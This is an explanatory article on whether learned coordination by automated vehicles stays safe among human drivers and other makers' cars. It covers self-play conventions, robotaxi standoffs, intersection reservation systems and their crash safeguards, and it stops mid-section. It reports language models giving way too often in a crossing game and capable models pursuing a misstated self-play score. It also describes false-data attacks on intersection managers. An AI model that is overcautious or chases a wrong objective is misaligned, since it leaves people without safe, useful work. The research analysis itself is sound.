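# Safety of learned coordination when automated vehicles share roads with people

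## Learned coordination and what changes when the other drivers differ

In an automated vehicle, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Most share the road with cyclists, pedestrians and cars that people drive. Researchers call traffic that combines automated and human-driven vehicles "mixed autonomy". The best-known automated vehicles are robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities.

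Much of driving is coordination. When two cars meet on a street with room for only one, neither driver gains from a collision, but one has to go first. People decide who goes first using traffic law, local habit and sometimes a wave. An automated vehicle can learn to decide this too, and what it learns depends heavily on who or what was driving the other cars during its training.

A vehicle that learns to coordinate learns a policy, the rule that turns what it observes (positions, speeds, lane markings, signals) into what it does. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but often it is a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. Reinforcement learning is one way to set those values. The policy controls a simulated vehicle and receives a numerical reward, perhaps points for progress and a big deduction for a crash. The training program then adjusts the values so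 that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and repeats this process an enormous number of times.

The simulator needs other traffic, and the designer has to choose what controls it. The easy choice is self-play, in which the other agents are copies of the policy being trained. Self-play needs no recordings of people, and it has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker. But those games are contests, while driving requires coordination. Drivers can usually coordinate in several good ways, and a policy that trains with its own copies only has to find one of them.

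Such a way of coordinating is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both conventions, and either is safe as long as everyone else does the same.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show how self-play leads to arbitrary conventions. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. An agent training with its own copy soon settles on one lever and scores 1.0 every time. A separately trained agent may settle on a different lever, and then the two score nothing when paired. If one of the ten levers is worth only 0.9 points, two strangers should both pull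 that one, because guessing among the other nine would match only one time in nine, for an average of about 0.11. Self-play never settles on the 0.9 lever, because an agent paired with its own copy can score 1.0 with any of the others. The training score doesn't show that the choice among those nine was arbitrary.

### People, other makers, other versions

Heterogeneity means differences among road users in how they decide, sense, move or communicate. For coordination, it helps to distinguish between people mixed with automated vehicles, automated vehicles from different makers, and automated vehicles from one maker that run different software versions.

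Of the other drivers an automated vehicle may meet, people matter most today because they make up most of the traffic. They are also the hardest to simulate. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that popular traffic simulators either move the surrounding cars by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories. Simple rules miss most of the variety among human drivers. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the tested vehicle does, so it cannot yield, hesitate or react angrily.

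Hu and colleagues illustrated their theory with autonomous vehicles from several firms that meet daily in novel situations. In October 2026 Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, described a video of three companies' robotaxis, a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab, facing off on a street in Austin, Texas. According to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news portal, parked cars lined both sides of the road. The Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, and several rounds of this did not clear the street. The article attributes the jam to the lack of any channel through which one company's cars could negotiate with another's. That is a reasonable guess, but the video cannot confirm it, since three cars from one company might have jammed in the same spot. A week or so later Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane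 Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported another standoff, which began when a car turned right into the wrong lane. That driving error explains the standoff without any clash of conventions.

A company that updates its fleet in stages has two policies on the road for a while, which is easy to overlook. Even retraining with the same code and the same reward can produce a different convention, as the lever game suggests, because training starts from random numbers. There is little public evidence of this from real streets. Cars from one maker do get stuck on each other. KTVU reported that two Waymos in San Francisco made what the company called "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street, and CarExpert counted a third Waymo caught in the same jam. Neither report gives the software versions, and two identical policies can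 also fail together in a situation that neither handles well, so the incident shows only that having the same maker does not guarantee coordination.

### Two conventions at one conflict point

A worked example shows how much risk mixing conventions adds. Two cars, one on a main road and the other on a side road, approach a conflict point, a patch of road that both need but only one can use at a time. Type A cars give priority to the car on the main road, while type B cars give priority to whichever car arrives first. Both rules are sensible, and two cars of the same type always agree on who goes first.

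When an A car meets a B car, four situations are equally likely if A is equally often on either road and the order of arrival is random and independent of the road.

| A's road | First to arrive | A's action | B's action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | A | Goes | Waits | Correct passage |
| Main | B | Goes | Goes | Both go |
| Side | A | Waits | Waits | Both wait |
| Side | B | Waits | Goes | Correct passage |

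So an A-B pair passes correctly in 50% of meetings, both cars go in 25%, and both wait in 25%. Testing A only against A and B only against B would never reveal this, because neither type would fail in those tests.

When both cars go, they conflict but do not necessarily crash. If both brake in time, they come to a standstill; if only one brakes, both get through after a close call. Braking therefore prevents a crash in some of the 25% of cases where both go, but some of those cases end with a blocked road. The cars then need a way to end the standstill, and a shared rule such as "creep forward after five seconds" can make both move at the same time again. Real standoffs do sometimes resolve. Miami New Times described two Waymos that sat motionless at an intersection in Miami Beach, with traffic building up behind one of them, until one car moved.

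The even split depends on the assumptions. Let q be the chance that the main-road car also arrives first. The two rules agree only in those meetings, so the pair passes correctly with probability q. Both cars go with probability (1 − q)/2, and both wait with the same probability. At q = 0.8, the conflict rate falls to 10%. Conventions that nearly agree are safer, but their failures are rarer in tests and easier to miss.

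The conflict rate also depends on the mix of traffic. Let p be the penetration rate of type B, its share of all vehicles, and suppose that cars meet at random and q is again one half. A and B then meet in 2p(1 − p) of all meetings, and both cars go in a quarter of those, or p(1 − p)/2 of all meetings. This rate peaks at 12.5% when the types are equally common. At p = 0.1 it falls to 4.5%, but the conflicts are unevenly distributed. A car of the rare type has a both-go conflict in 22.5% of its meetings, compared with 2.5% for a car of the common type, so a newcomer to a road where everyone else shares a different convention is in the worst position.

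### Yielding to an ambulance under two sets of rules

The driving experiment with learned systems that comes closest to this example is in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a long survey by Hammond, Chan and colleagues that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. They call the failure miscoordination, meaning that agents share a clear objective but cannot coordinate their behaviour to reach it.

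The researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, by continuing its training on a small specialised set of examples. One copy was trained on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which in the experiment meant pulling to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples as question-and-answer pairs, and people checked them. In each test, an ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision, a separate model that could read images, described the scene in words, and each fine-tuned model then chose a discrete action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". A run counted as a failure if the two choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

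The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while two untuned GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40. A failure meant a blocked path, and the simulation had no collisions. Some summaries wrongly describe the 31 failures as crashes.

The result fits the theory, perhaps a little too neatly. The researchers built the clash in, so the experiment shows that language models will carry a trained convention into a situation where it does harm, which few people would have doubted. The baseline also has a weakness, because Hammond and colleagues compare the clashing pair with untuned models and report no runs with two copies of the American model or two of the Indian one. Those runs would separate the effect of incompatible rules from the other effects of fine-tuning. The researchers call the experiment simple and caution that it may not carry over to vehicles with complex sensors and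 continuous control. GPT-3.5 was already an old model at the time, and by late 2026 it is many generations behind.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, except in split-second decisions and in settings where communication is impractical. Much of driving meets one of these conditions, so better models may not be enough to solve the problem.

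### What cooperative games have shown

Most controlled evidence on learned conventions comes from games, where researchers can swap partners freely without risking injury. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a version of *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and earn points for each soup they serve. Agents trained by self-play did very well when paired with themselves and far worse with a computer model of human play. They also did worse with real people than with themselves, but the gap was smaller.

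The paper explains why self-play works for Go but can fail in shared tasks. In a contest, an agent plans for its opponent's strongest reply, so a weaker reply can only help the agent. In a shared task, the agent plans for its partner's best move, so both lose if the partner does something else. The loss can be large. In the paper's example, the agent aims for a joint reward of 8 and the pair gets 1. A driver who pulls out because the other car "should" yield is relying on the other driver in the same way.

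The results were starker in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve self-play agents by the same method, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their own training partners, but 2.52 when paired with one another. In one pairing, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second". The equivalent on the road would be cars from one manufacturer running different versions of its software.

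The same researchers then tested agents with 20 members of a board-game club. The players averaged 9.15 with a leading self-play agent and 15.75 with an agent trained by the new method, other-play. Other-play randomly relabels the card colours during training so that the agents cannot develop a private colour code. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but this compatibility did not carry over to people.

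More recently, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, asked current language models to write game-playing policies as ordinary program code that would work with partners built by someone else. On six kitchens of a harder *Overcooked*, agents trained by plain self-play still coordinated poorly with separately trained copies, scoring −81 to 40 points with them compared with 145 to 195 with themselves. But policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 130 to 218 with separately written ones. In Hanabi, the researchers also gave the models a written description of the conventions that human players use. The resulting policies scored about 20 with a bot that follows those conventions, compared with 4 to 6 for the standard learned agents.

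This is real progress, and it points to written rules as a remedy, which roads already have in part. But it does not solve the old problem by itself. When Chirra and colleagues told the same models to maximise the self-play score instead, the more capable ones wrote policies with a larger gap between their scores with themselves and their scores with others. So a stronger model is better at pursuing whichever goal it is given, even if that goal is the wrong one. The Hanabi partners were also bots, some trained on human games, and the researchers warn against reading the results as evidence of safe coordination with people in the real world.

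In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with 73 people in two kitchens. Their best agent, which had trained with many different partners in many different kitchens, outscored every rival method. In a simpler foraging task, agents that had trained with copies of themselves across many layouts coped with a new layout, but scored only about half as much as the paper's agent when the partner was also new. A driving policy trained at every junction in a city, but only among copies of itself, could have similar trouble with unfamiliar drivers.

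### What "safe" can mean

The games mostly measure success by points, but roads need a more careful measure. A low number of collisions, the obvious measure, is not enough on its own, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*. In their computer game, a pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing, and each player adjusts speed to get across first without being hit. They recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 people, then put five language models in one player's place at moments taken from the recordings. Three models raised the estimated chance of a collision without any benefit. A fourth, GPT-5.4-Mini, lowered it by giving way too often. Prompts that put collision avoidance first generally made the models overcautious.

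The remedy that worked was to describe in the prompt what had distinguished the smooth human encounters: the outcome becomes clear early, one side claims priority while the other yields, and both respect whoever has the better position. Three of the models then collided less often than people did, while still going first about as often. The game had only two speed keys and was very different from driving on a street, but it measured both collisions and how often the models went first.

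Reducing the severity of collisions is a separate goal from reducing their number. In a plain count, a scrape at walking pace and a fatal impact are one event each, and a policy can improve either severity or number while worsening the other. People can also be harmed without a collision. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, reported that hard braking had injured test drivers.

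An automated car that stops and blocks the road can delay an ambulance or strand its passengers, but collision records don't capture these harms. According to Fortune (2026), more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, some of them on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

Harm that shifts to other road users is the hardest to measure. A car that brakes sharply whenever a situation is uncertain may never hit anything but still cause collisions among the drivers behind it. Safety figures that cover only the automated vehicle, or only the collisions that were its fault, leave those crashes out. Trained driving policies can also rely on other drivers to yield, which shifts extra braking, delay and risk onto people who never agreed to take part. Detecting these harms requires comparing everyone's crashes and delays on the same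 roads with and without automated vehicles.

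## Intersections that vehicles cross by reservation

The type A and type B cars in the worked example fail because each follows its own rule about who goes first and cannot find out the other's. One remedy is to let a program at the junction decide. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) gave the fullest account of such a system, which Dresner and Stone had been developing at the University of Texas at Austin since at least 2004. The system uses no learning, and people wrote all its rules in advance. This makes it a good benchmark for what explicit rules can guarantee when cars differ, and a point of comparison for later work in which robot vehicles learn to control junctions themselves.

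### From request to crossing

A program called a driver agent drives each car. Another program, the intersection manager, sits at the junction and grants or refuses cars space and time inside it. Dresner and Stone compare the arrangement to booking a hotel room, where the guest gives the dates and the hotel decides without having to explain its policy. A crossing goes like this:

1. The approaching car sends a request. It gives the car's expected arrival time, speed and lane, the turn it wants to make, and physical data such as its length, width and braking power.
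2. The manager divides the junction into a grid of n by n tiles. It simulates the car's crossing in small time steps and notes which tiles the car would cover at each moment.
3. If another car already holds one of those tiles at that moment, the crossing fails. The manager tries a crossing in which the car accelerates as hard as it can, then one at constant speed, and rejects the request if both fail.
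4. If a crossing works, the manager reserves its tiles and sends a confirmation. This sets the arrival time, how early or late the car may be, and the acceleration it must follow inside the junction.
5. The car keeps to the reservation, or cancels it if it cannot arrive on time. Once across, it can send a "done" message so that the manager can clear the record.

A car may not enter without a reservation. If its request is rejected, it slows down and sends another. Dresner and Stone call the policy "first come, first served" because the first car to request a tile gets it.

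Reservations can pack traffic tightly. Suppose, for illustration, that each tile is one metre square and a five-metre car crosses at 20 metres per second. The car covers any one tile for 0.3 seconds, the time it needs to travel its own length plus the tile's. If the manager keeps a buffer of 0.1 seconds between cars, a car from the side road may enter that tile 0.1 seconds after the first car leaves it. The two cars are then about two metres apart, which would look like a near miss to a person in either one.

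The buffers allow for ordinary errors. A time buffer covers cars that run slightly early or late, and a small fixed margin around each car covers steering errors. Tiles at the edge of the junction get a longer time buffer because cars leaving by the same lane end up one behind the other. Without the longer buffer, a fast car could come out right behind a slow one that had just turned and be unable to stop in time.

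Lost messages cause delay but no collisions. A car drives as though it has no reservation until the confirmation arrives, so if a request or confirmation is lost, the car tries again. At worst, some tiles stay reserved but unused for a while.

Avoiding collisions was easier than keeping traffic moving. In an early version, cars had to hold a constant speed inside the junction, so a car that had slowed down while waiting for a reservation crossed slowly and held its tiles for longer. The next car then had to slow down even more, and in heavy traffic this ended in deadlock. Another early problem was that cars further back in a lane reserved tiles that the front car needed, even though they could not get past it to use them.

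To fix this second problem, the manager uses each car's request to estimate its distance from the intersection. If the request gives an expected arrival time T and speed v, the manager takes the car's distance at time t to be v(T − t). A car due in four seconds at 10 metres per second counts as 40 metres away. If the manager rejects that car, it also rejects requests from further back in the same lane until a car at 40 metres or closer gets a reservation. The cars in these simulations blocked each other even though they all ran the same program and obeyed every rule.

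With these repairs, the system kept delays very short in simulation. At a junction with three lanes in each direction and only automated cars, the average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in the heavier traffic. It was always within a second of what it would have been if cars could pass through one another. Dresner and Stone reported that the system cut delays roughly a hundredfold compared with traffic lights.

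### What the guarantee covers

The promise that matters most for mixed traffic is in *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007), which explains that every manufacturer can write its own driver agent and every city its own policy for the manager, without any program having to know how the others work. All cars will cross safely as long as every one of them follows the protocol.

Reservations completely remove the conflict between the A and B cars. Neither car uses its own rule to decide when to enter, so they no longer both go in a quarter of their meetings. The cars can still differ in how hard they accelerate or how early they send a request, but the manager accounts for the physical differences when it simulates each crossing. The protocol is also a convention, but it is written down, so a manufacturer can read it and test a car against it, which is impossible with a habit that a policy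 learned while training with copies of itself.

Dresner and Stone exclude gross mechanical failures and extraordinary events such as natural disasters from their guarantee, and they note that no system can stop a suicidal driver from steering into oncoming traffic. The guarantee also covers only collisions, not whether every road gets a fair share of the junction. Zhong, Nejad and Lee (2020), in *Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Intersection Management*, point out that first come, first served favours roads with more lanes, because more cars at the front of a queue can send requests at once. A single car from a side road can also break up a group moving smoothly along the main road.

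The larger problem is that people cannot take part. A human driver cannot send a request with an exact arrival time or follow an acceleration schedule to the tenth of a second. In their survey, Zhong and colleagues found that only a few reservation designs worked with human-driven cars.

### Traffic lights for people, reservations for automated cars

Dresner and Stone's *Sharing the Road* introduced a policy called FCFS-Light, which uses ordinary traffic lights to communicate with people because drivers already understand them and many junctions already have them. The intersection manager controls the lights. It assumes there is a human driver everywhere one could be, rather than trying to predict what any particular driver will do.

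While a lane has a green or yellow light, every tile that a car from that lane could use is off-limits to automated cars from other lanes. The yellow light lasts long enough for a driver who has entered the junction to clear it. If an automated car will arrive on green, the manager confirms its request at once. If the car will arrive on red, the manager simulates the crossing as usual and lets the car through if none of the tiles it would use is reserved or off-limits. In the fuller 2008 version, the manager rejects a car that would arrive on yellow.

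How much room this leaves for automated cars depends on what the researchers call the light model:

- In the all-lanes model, each direction in turn gets a green light in all its lanes, much as at many junctions today. The green lanes take up so much of the junction that automated cars facing a red light can only turn right.
- In the single-lane model, only one lane has a green light at a time. Most of the junction stays open to reservations, but with three lanes on each of four approaches, the green light has to visit twelve lanes before it comes back to a waiting driver.

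If every car has a human driver, FCFS-Light with the all-lanes model works exactly like a normal traffic light. If the manager keeps all the lights red, FCFS-Light becomes the original reservation system, and human drivers never get a green light. For pedestrians and cyclists, the researchers suggest ordinary push-button signals but report no experiments with them.

In the simulations, average delay fell each time the share of human drivers fell. With the all-lanes model and half the cars automated, human drivers waited slightly longer than automated cars but no longer than at an ordinary traffic light. Average delay fell only slightly in this case, and much more with the single-lane model, which the researchers intended for traffic with fewer than 10% human drivers.

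When human drivers made up 5% of traffic, they waited much longer than the average car. In light traffic they waited longer than they would have at an ordinary traffic light, but in heavy traffic they did better, because an ordinary light could not have handled that many cars. Dresner and Stone conclude that the benefit to the other 95% far outweighs the human drivers' delays. That may be right for total waiting time, but the longer waits fall on people who have not bought an automated car or cannot afford one. Dresner and Stone suggest that a light model that reacts to individual human drivers could shorten the waits.

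A later simulation gives a clearer picture of when the benefits arrive. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Technical Report*, describe a simulator for a hybrid protocol in which human drivers need a green light and automated cars need a reservation. They modelled three real intersections in Utah, using traffic counts from one Friday in March 2019. At one of them, State Street at 800 North, the average delay in seconds was as follows:

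| Automated share of traffic | Fixed-time signals | Signals that respond to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.6 | 30.0 |
| 10% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 34.2 | 21.8 |
| 90% | 15.3 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Even with no automated cars, replacing fixed-time signals with responsive ones saved more time than automating half the traffic. With fixed-time signals, automating the last 10% of cars saved 14.4 seconds, about as much as automating the first 70%. A city that judged the system by average delay would therefore have a strong reason to make the last human drivers wait, or to keep them off the road.

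Giving automated cars more freedom did not always help either. At one of the other junctions, the researchers let automated cars turn from lanes where human drivers could not. The average delay rose from at least 83 seconds with no automated cars to at least 109 seconds when they made up 20% of traffic. A likely cause is that an automated car waiting to make an unusual turn holds up human drivers behind it who have a green light.

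### One stopped car

A system that moves cars quickly by letting them narrowly miss each other has little margin for error when something breaks. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this by making one simulated car stop inside the intersection. They picked a random point and stopped the first car to cross its horizontal or vertical coordinate. Any car that touched a stopped car also stopped permanently, and the simulation ran for another 60 seconds. The table gives the average number of crashed cars, including the one they stopped.

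| Safeguards | All automated, 3 lanes | All automated, 6 lanes | 5% human, 3 lanes | 5% human, 6 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 90.9 | 19.3 | 49.3 |
| Manager stops granting reservations | 2.63 | 3.23 | 2.23 | 2.35 |
| Same, and 60% of cars receive a warning | 1.89 | 2.69 | 1.72 | 1.98 |
| Same, and all cars receive a warning | 1.36 | 1.77 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

The pile-ups happened because the cars ignored their own sensor readings. In normal operation, a car crossing the junction constantly detects others that seem about to hit it. If it braked for them, it would miss its reserved times and occupy tiles reserved for other cars. The driver agent therefore disregards the cars it detects in the junction and relies on the manager. This works only as long as the manager's information about the junction is correct. Once a car had stopped on road that the manager treated as empty, others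 drove into it one after another, and with no safeguards the manager kept sending more.

Most of the improvement came from the simplest safeguard, which was for the manager to stop granting reservations. This alone cut the six-lane average from 90.9 crashed cars to 3.23, even though no car received a warning. It took about three seconds to have any effect because cars that already held reservations still entered. A warning acts faster. Cars that receive it outside the junction stay out if they can stop in time, and those inside go back to relying on their sensors. The researchers decided against making every car stop at once, because cars that would otherwise have got clear would have become new obstacles.

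The safeguards also made the crashes milder. Dresner and Stone added up the squared speeds of the crashing cars as a rough measure of damage. In the six-lane junction with only automated cars, this total fell by a factor of more than 25 when the manager stopped granting reservations, and it halved again when every car received the warning.

The runs with a few human drivers, in the table's right-hand columns, have lower figures but had only a third of the traffic, so the two sets are not directly comparable and do not show that human drivers make the junction safer. The researchers attribute the lower figures to FCFS-Light's wider margins and to the simulated people watching the road ahead. Both may have helped, but the lighter traffic also meant that far fewer cars could collide. In proportion to the number of arriving cars, the unprotected runs with people were worse. That ratio is not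 a fair measure either, because a small junction soon fills with wrecks and has no room for more.

All the figures in the table assume that the crash is reported to the manager immediately. Dresner and Stone also simulated delayed reports. For short delays, each second did about as much harm as a fifth of the cars not receiving the manager's warning, and after five seconds the warning was almost useless. Dresner and Stone imagined a device like an airbag trigger that would report a crash by radio. An ordinary human-driven car has no such device, so if one stalls in the junction, the manager has to detect it with cameras, which they expected to be much slower.

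From these results, the researchers argue that the system would be safer overall than today's roads. They use the six-lane figure of 3.23 crashed cars and assume, conservatively, that an accident today involves only one. On those numbers, the system would be safer if accidents became about 70% less frequent. The researchers expect more than 80% fewer cars to crash, because one federal report attributed over 95% of accidents to driver error, which automated cars would remove.

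The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out accidents caused by faulty software, bad sensors or mistakes by the manager. With people driving 5% of the cars, some driver error would also remain. The 3.23 figure comes from only one kind of failure, a car that stops abruptly. The researchers wanted to test others, such as locked steering or a stuck accelerator.

Au, Fok and colleagues, in *Evasion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles at Intersections*, found a further weakness in the safeguards. After a warning, each car inside the junction makes its own emergency move, so two cars that dodge at the same time can hit each other, and a car may have no free space to dodge into. They proposed working out the escape routes before any car enters. For each request, their manager simulates every failure on a list, such as a burst tire, a stuck accelerator or a loss of power, at every moment of the crossing.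 It then searches for a plan that keeps all the other cars from crashing. If it finds one, it reserves the space the plan needs; otherwise it refuses the car entry.

In each plan, a car either carries on or turns in one of seven directions and brakes, so each car has eight options. Five cars therefore have about 33,000 possible combinations and ten cars more than a billion, although the search can stop at the first combination that works. These plans let the researchers state a guarantee that holds even when a car breaks down, as long as the failure is on the list, the manager detects it in time and no second failure happens at nearly the same moment. They see no obvious way to cover every possible failure except by letting only one car into the junction at a time.

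### Drivers who run red lights

Dresner and Stone name running red lights among the three leading causes of fatal collisions, but their simulated drivers go through a yellow or red light only if it is too late to brake. The experiments with 5% human drivers therefore show what happens when a car breaks down near law-abiding people, but do not test what happens when people break the law.

The guarantee fails when a driver enters on red. The off-limits tiles protect a driver who enters on green or yellow, but a driver who enters on red crosses tiles that the manager may have given to an automated car, and that car is ignoring its sensors. Dresner and Stone rightly remark that running a red light at a busy junction today may also make a collision unavoidable, but there the people with a green light can see the offender and brake. In the reservation system, the automated cars do not react until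 the manager has detected the problem and sent a warning.

The single-lane model exposes a driver who runs a red light to traffic from more directions. At an ordinary junction, that driver has to get across the traffic that has a green light, but under the single-lane model, automated cars from every direction may be crossing on red. A driver who sees an automated car in front go through a red light may also follow it without thinking.

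The safeguards would probably come too late to prevent the first collision. At 15 metres per second, a car clears a junction 24 metres wide in about two seconds, but in the failure experiment, refusing new reservations took about three seconds to have any effect. A manager with good roadside sensors could respond sooner by tracking how drivers approach. A car at that speed that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop, so if it is closer than that to a red light and still hasn't slowed down, it will enter the junction. This gives the manager a second and a half of notice, which is enough to keep some automated cars out but not to clear the cars already inside.

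### Rogue vehicles and false messages

An automated car can break the protocol too, either by leaving its planned path or by misreporting where it is. *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues*, a 2020 news article from Arizona State University, describes R2IM, a system for handling such cars. Cameras at the junction compare each car's movement with its plan. If a car strays beyond a set tolerance, the manager declares it "rogue" and warns the others. The manager also spaces the crossings far enough apart that a car can speed up or brake at any moment without hitting anyone.

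The team tried this with one-tenth-scale cars and then in simulation. Over 20 simulated hours of traffic, they injected 500 faults, 110 of which could have caused an accident, and there were no collisions. That is encouraging, although zero collisions in 110 dangerous cases is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%. The article describes the faults as sudden acceleration or braking. Wider spacing along a car's announced path would not protect against a car that announces it will go straight and then turns left, because the car enters tiles outside that path. The wider spacing must also reduce some of the speed advantage that made reservations attractive, though the article gives no figure for this.

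False messages can also be deliberate. Digital signatures let the manager check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it in transit, but they do not show that its contents are true. *Detection of Cyber-Attacks in Collaborative Intersection Control* (2021) therefore proposes also checking the vehicles' reports for false data.

If an attacker reports a car that does not exist, the manager reserves space for nothing and real cars wait. If a real car reports the wrong position, the manager may give its space to another car, which is more dangerous. The usual defense against invented cars is to ignore them, but ignoring a real car by mistake creates the same danger. *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a system that gives each car a trust score and no longer requires other cars to yield to a suspected fake. A car directly behind the suspect is exempt from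 yielding only if its own sensors show that the road ahead is empty. This protects a real car that the system has wrongly marked as fake, as long as the sensors of the car behind it work.

### Proofs of safety for mixed traffic

*Safe Intersection Management for Mixed Transportation Systems with Human-Driven and Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Hsieh and Kumar, 2018) presents a design and a mathematical proof that it is safe for any mix of human and automated drivers. Automated cars request permission by radio, and human drivers follow the lights. The model allows human drivers to change speed at any time, react more slowly than automated cars and brake less hard.

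The main difficulty is that a person cannot confirm having understood anything. The manager may turn a light green to let one driver through, and three more behind that driver will think that it is meant for them. The design therefore keeps a list of "uncertain" drivers, people who would be too close to stop if the light changed. A driver moving at speed v needs a distance of

v²/(2b) + VR + s,

where b is the driver's hardest braking, V the speed limit, R the reaction time and s a margin for the size of the car. With v and V at 15 metres per second, braking of 5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a margin of 5 metres, this comes to 50 metres. The manager treats everyone within that distance of a green light as someone who will enter. It grants an automated car permission only if its path does not cross the path of any of these drivers or of any car that already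 has permission, and it keeps the light yellow until everyone who cannot stop has passed.

In Dresner and Stone's system, two cars can use the same tile a fraction of a second apart. Liu and colleagues' design avoids these near misses by making one car wait until the other has left the junction if their paths cross. That surely lets fewer cars through in heavy traffic, but a driver who makes a small mistake is much less likely to hit anyone.

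The design also protects the people behind an automated car. If a human driver is following, the automated car never plans to brake harder than that driver could, and it leaves enough room in front to make this possible. This partly addresses the problem of automated cars avoiding a collision but causing one behind them. Few of the other reservation designs account for this problem.

The important conditions of the proof concern people. Human drivers must stop at red lights when they can and keep a safe distance from the car in front. Liu and colleagues defend the second condition by pointing out that without it, even a junction with only human drivers would not be safe. That is reasonable, but the proof then shows only that the design adds no new danger among drivers who obey the rules, and does not cover a driver who runs a red light. The manager also uses turn signals to predict where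 people are going, so paths it assumes are separate may cross if a driver forgets to signal, or signals left and goes straight. Parks-Young and Sharon add that Liu and colleagues did not test their design empirically, so there is no evidence of how much delay it causes.

All the designs that admit people rely on traffic lights to direct them. If the lights lose power, as many did in San Francisco in December 2025, the intersection manager can still send messages to automated cars but cannot signal a human driver to stop.

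### Tests with physical vehicles

The physical tests are small compared with the simulations. Dresner and Stone describe earlier work by Kolodko and Vlacic, who tried a similar scheme with robots about 30 centimetres across and then with two-seat vehicles that could reach 30 kilometres per hour. That scheme required every vehicle to cooperate. Au and colleagues tested their evasion plans with two model cars. In a run without a plan, one car stalled in the middle of the junction and the other hit it. When they repeated the run with an evasion plan, the second car turned left and missed the stalled one.

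*Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) reported tests on a small model junction where a roadside system sets each car's speed. In one test, five automated cars approached the junction at up to half a metre per second, and the system slowed one to let a higher-priority car go first. In another, a human-driven vehicle joined the traffic, and once it had crossed, the system went back to managing the automated cars by priority. According to the paper, researchers had until then evaluated this kind of intersection management mainly in simulation.

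Even at this scale, the sensors made mistakes, at one moment detecting a vehicle that wasn't there and missing a real one. A false detection makes other cars wait unnecessarily. A missed vehicle is more serious, especially if a person is driving it, because then it sends no messages that could correct the error.

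## Robot vehicles that learn to control junctions without signals

Reservation systems need traffic lights once human drivers join the traffic. Weizi Li, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, and several co-authors have tried to do without the lights and the intersection manager. In their simulations, some of the cars are "robot vehicles", automated cars that learn when to enter a junction and when to stop at its edge. A robot vehicle that stops holds back the drivers behind it, so it works like a red light for its lane.

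In *Learning to Control and Coordinate Mixed Traffic Through Robot Vehicles*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) rebuilt six junctions from Colorado Springs, Colorado, in the traffic simulator SUMO, using the city's counts of turning cars. They trained one policy at four of the junctions and kept the other two for testing. Every robot vehicle runs a copy of this policy and makes its own decision once a second.

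### Stop or Go

The policy takes control of the vehicle 30 metres before the junction. It receives the vehicle's distance from the junction and, for each of eight streams of traffic (straight ahead and left from each of four approaches), the length of the queue and the average wait. It also receives a map that divides each stream's path across the junction into ten segments and marks each one free or occupied. The vehicle's own sensors supply the map, but the queue figures come by radio from other robot vehicles. Cars driven by people don't send this data, so the policy underestimates the queues when robot vehicles are rare.

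The policy chooses between Go, where the vehicle accelerates as hard as it can, and Stop, where it brakes to a halt at the edge of the junction. The reward is w for Go and −w for Stop, where w is the average wait in the vehicle's own stream divided by 200 seconds. If a Go conflicts with another vehicle, the reward is reduced by 1. With an average wait of 40 seconds, the reward is 0.2 for a clear Go, −0.2 for Stop and −0.8 for a conflicting Go.

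This reward penalizes conflict least when queues are worst. Once the average wait passes 100 seconds, w is above 0.5, and a conflicting Go earns more than Stop. Training also counts later rewards, so the policy will not necessarily learn to enter despite a conflict after a long wait.

The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing. It describes how drivers follow each other but not how two drivers work out who goes first.

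### Waiting times

Wang and colleagues compared their robot vehicles with the signal program the city uses. The table shows how much the average wait fell at the four training junctions. A negative figure means people waited longer than they would have at the lights.
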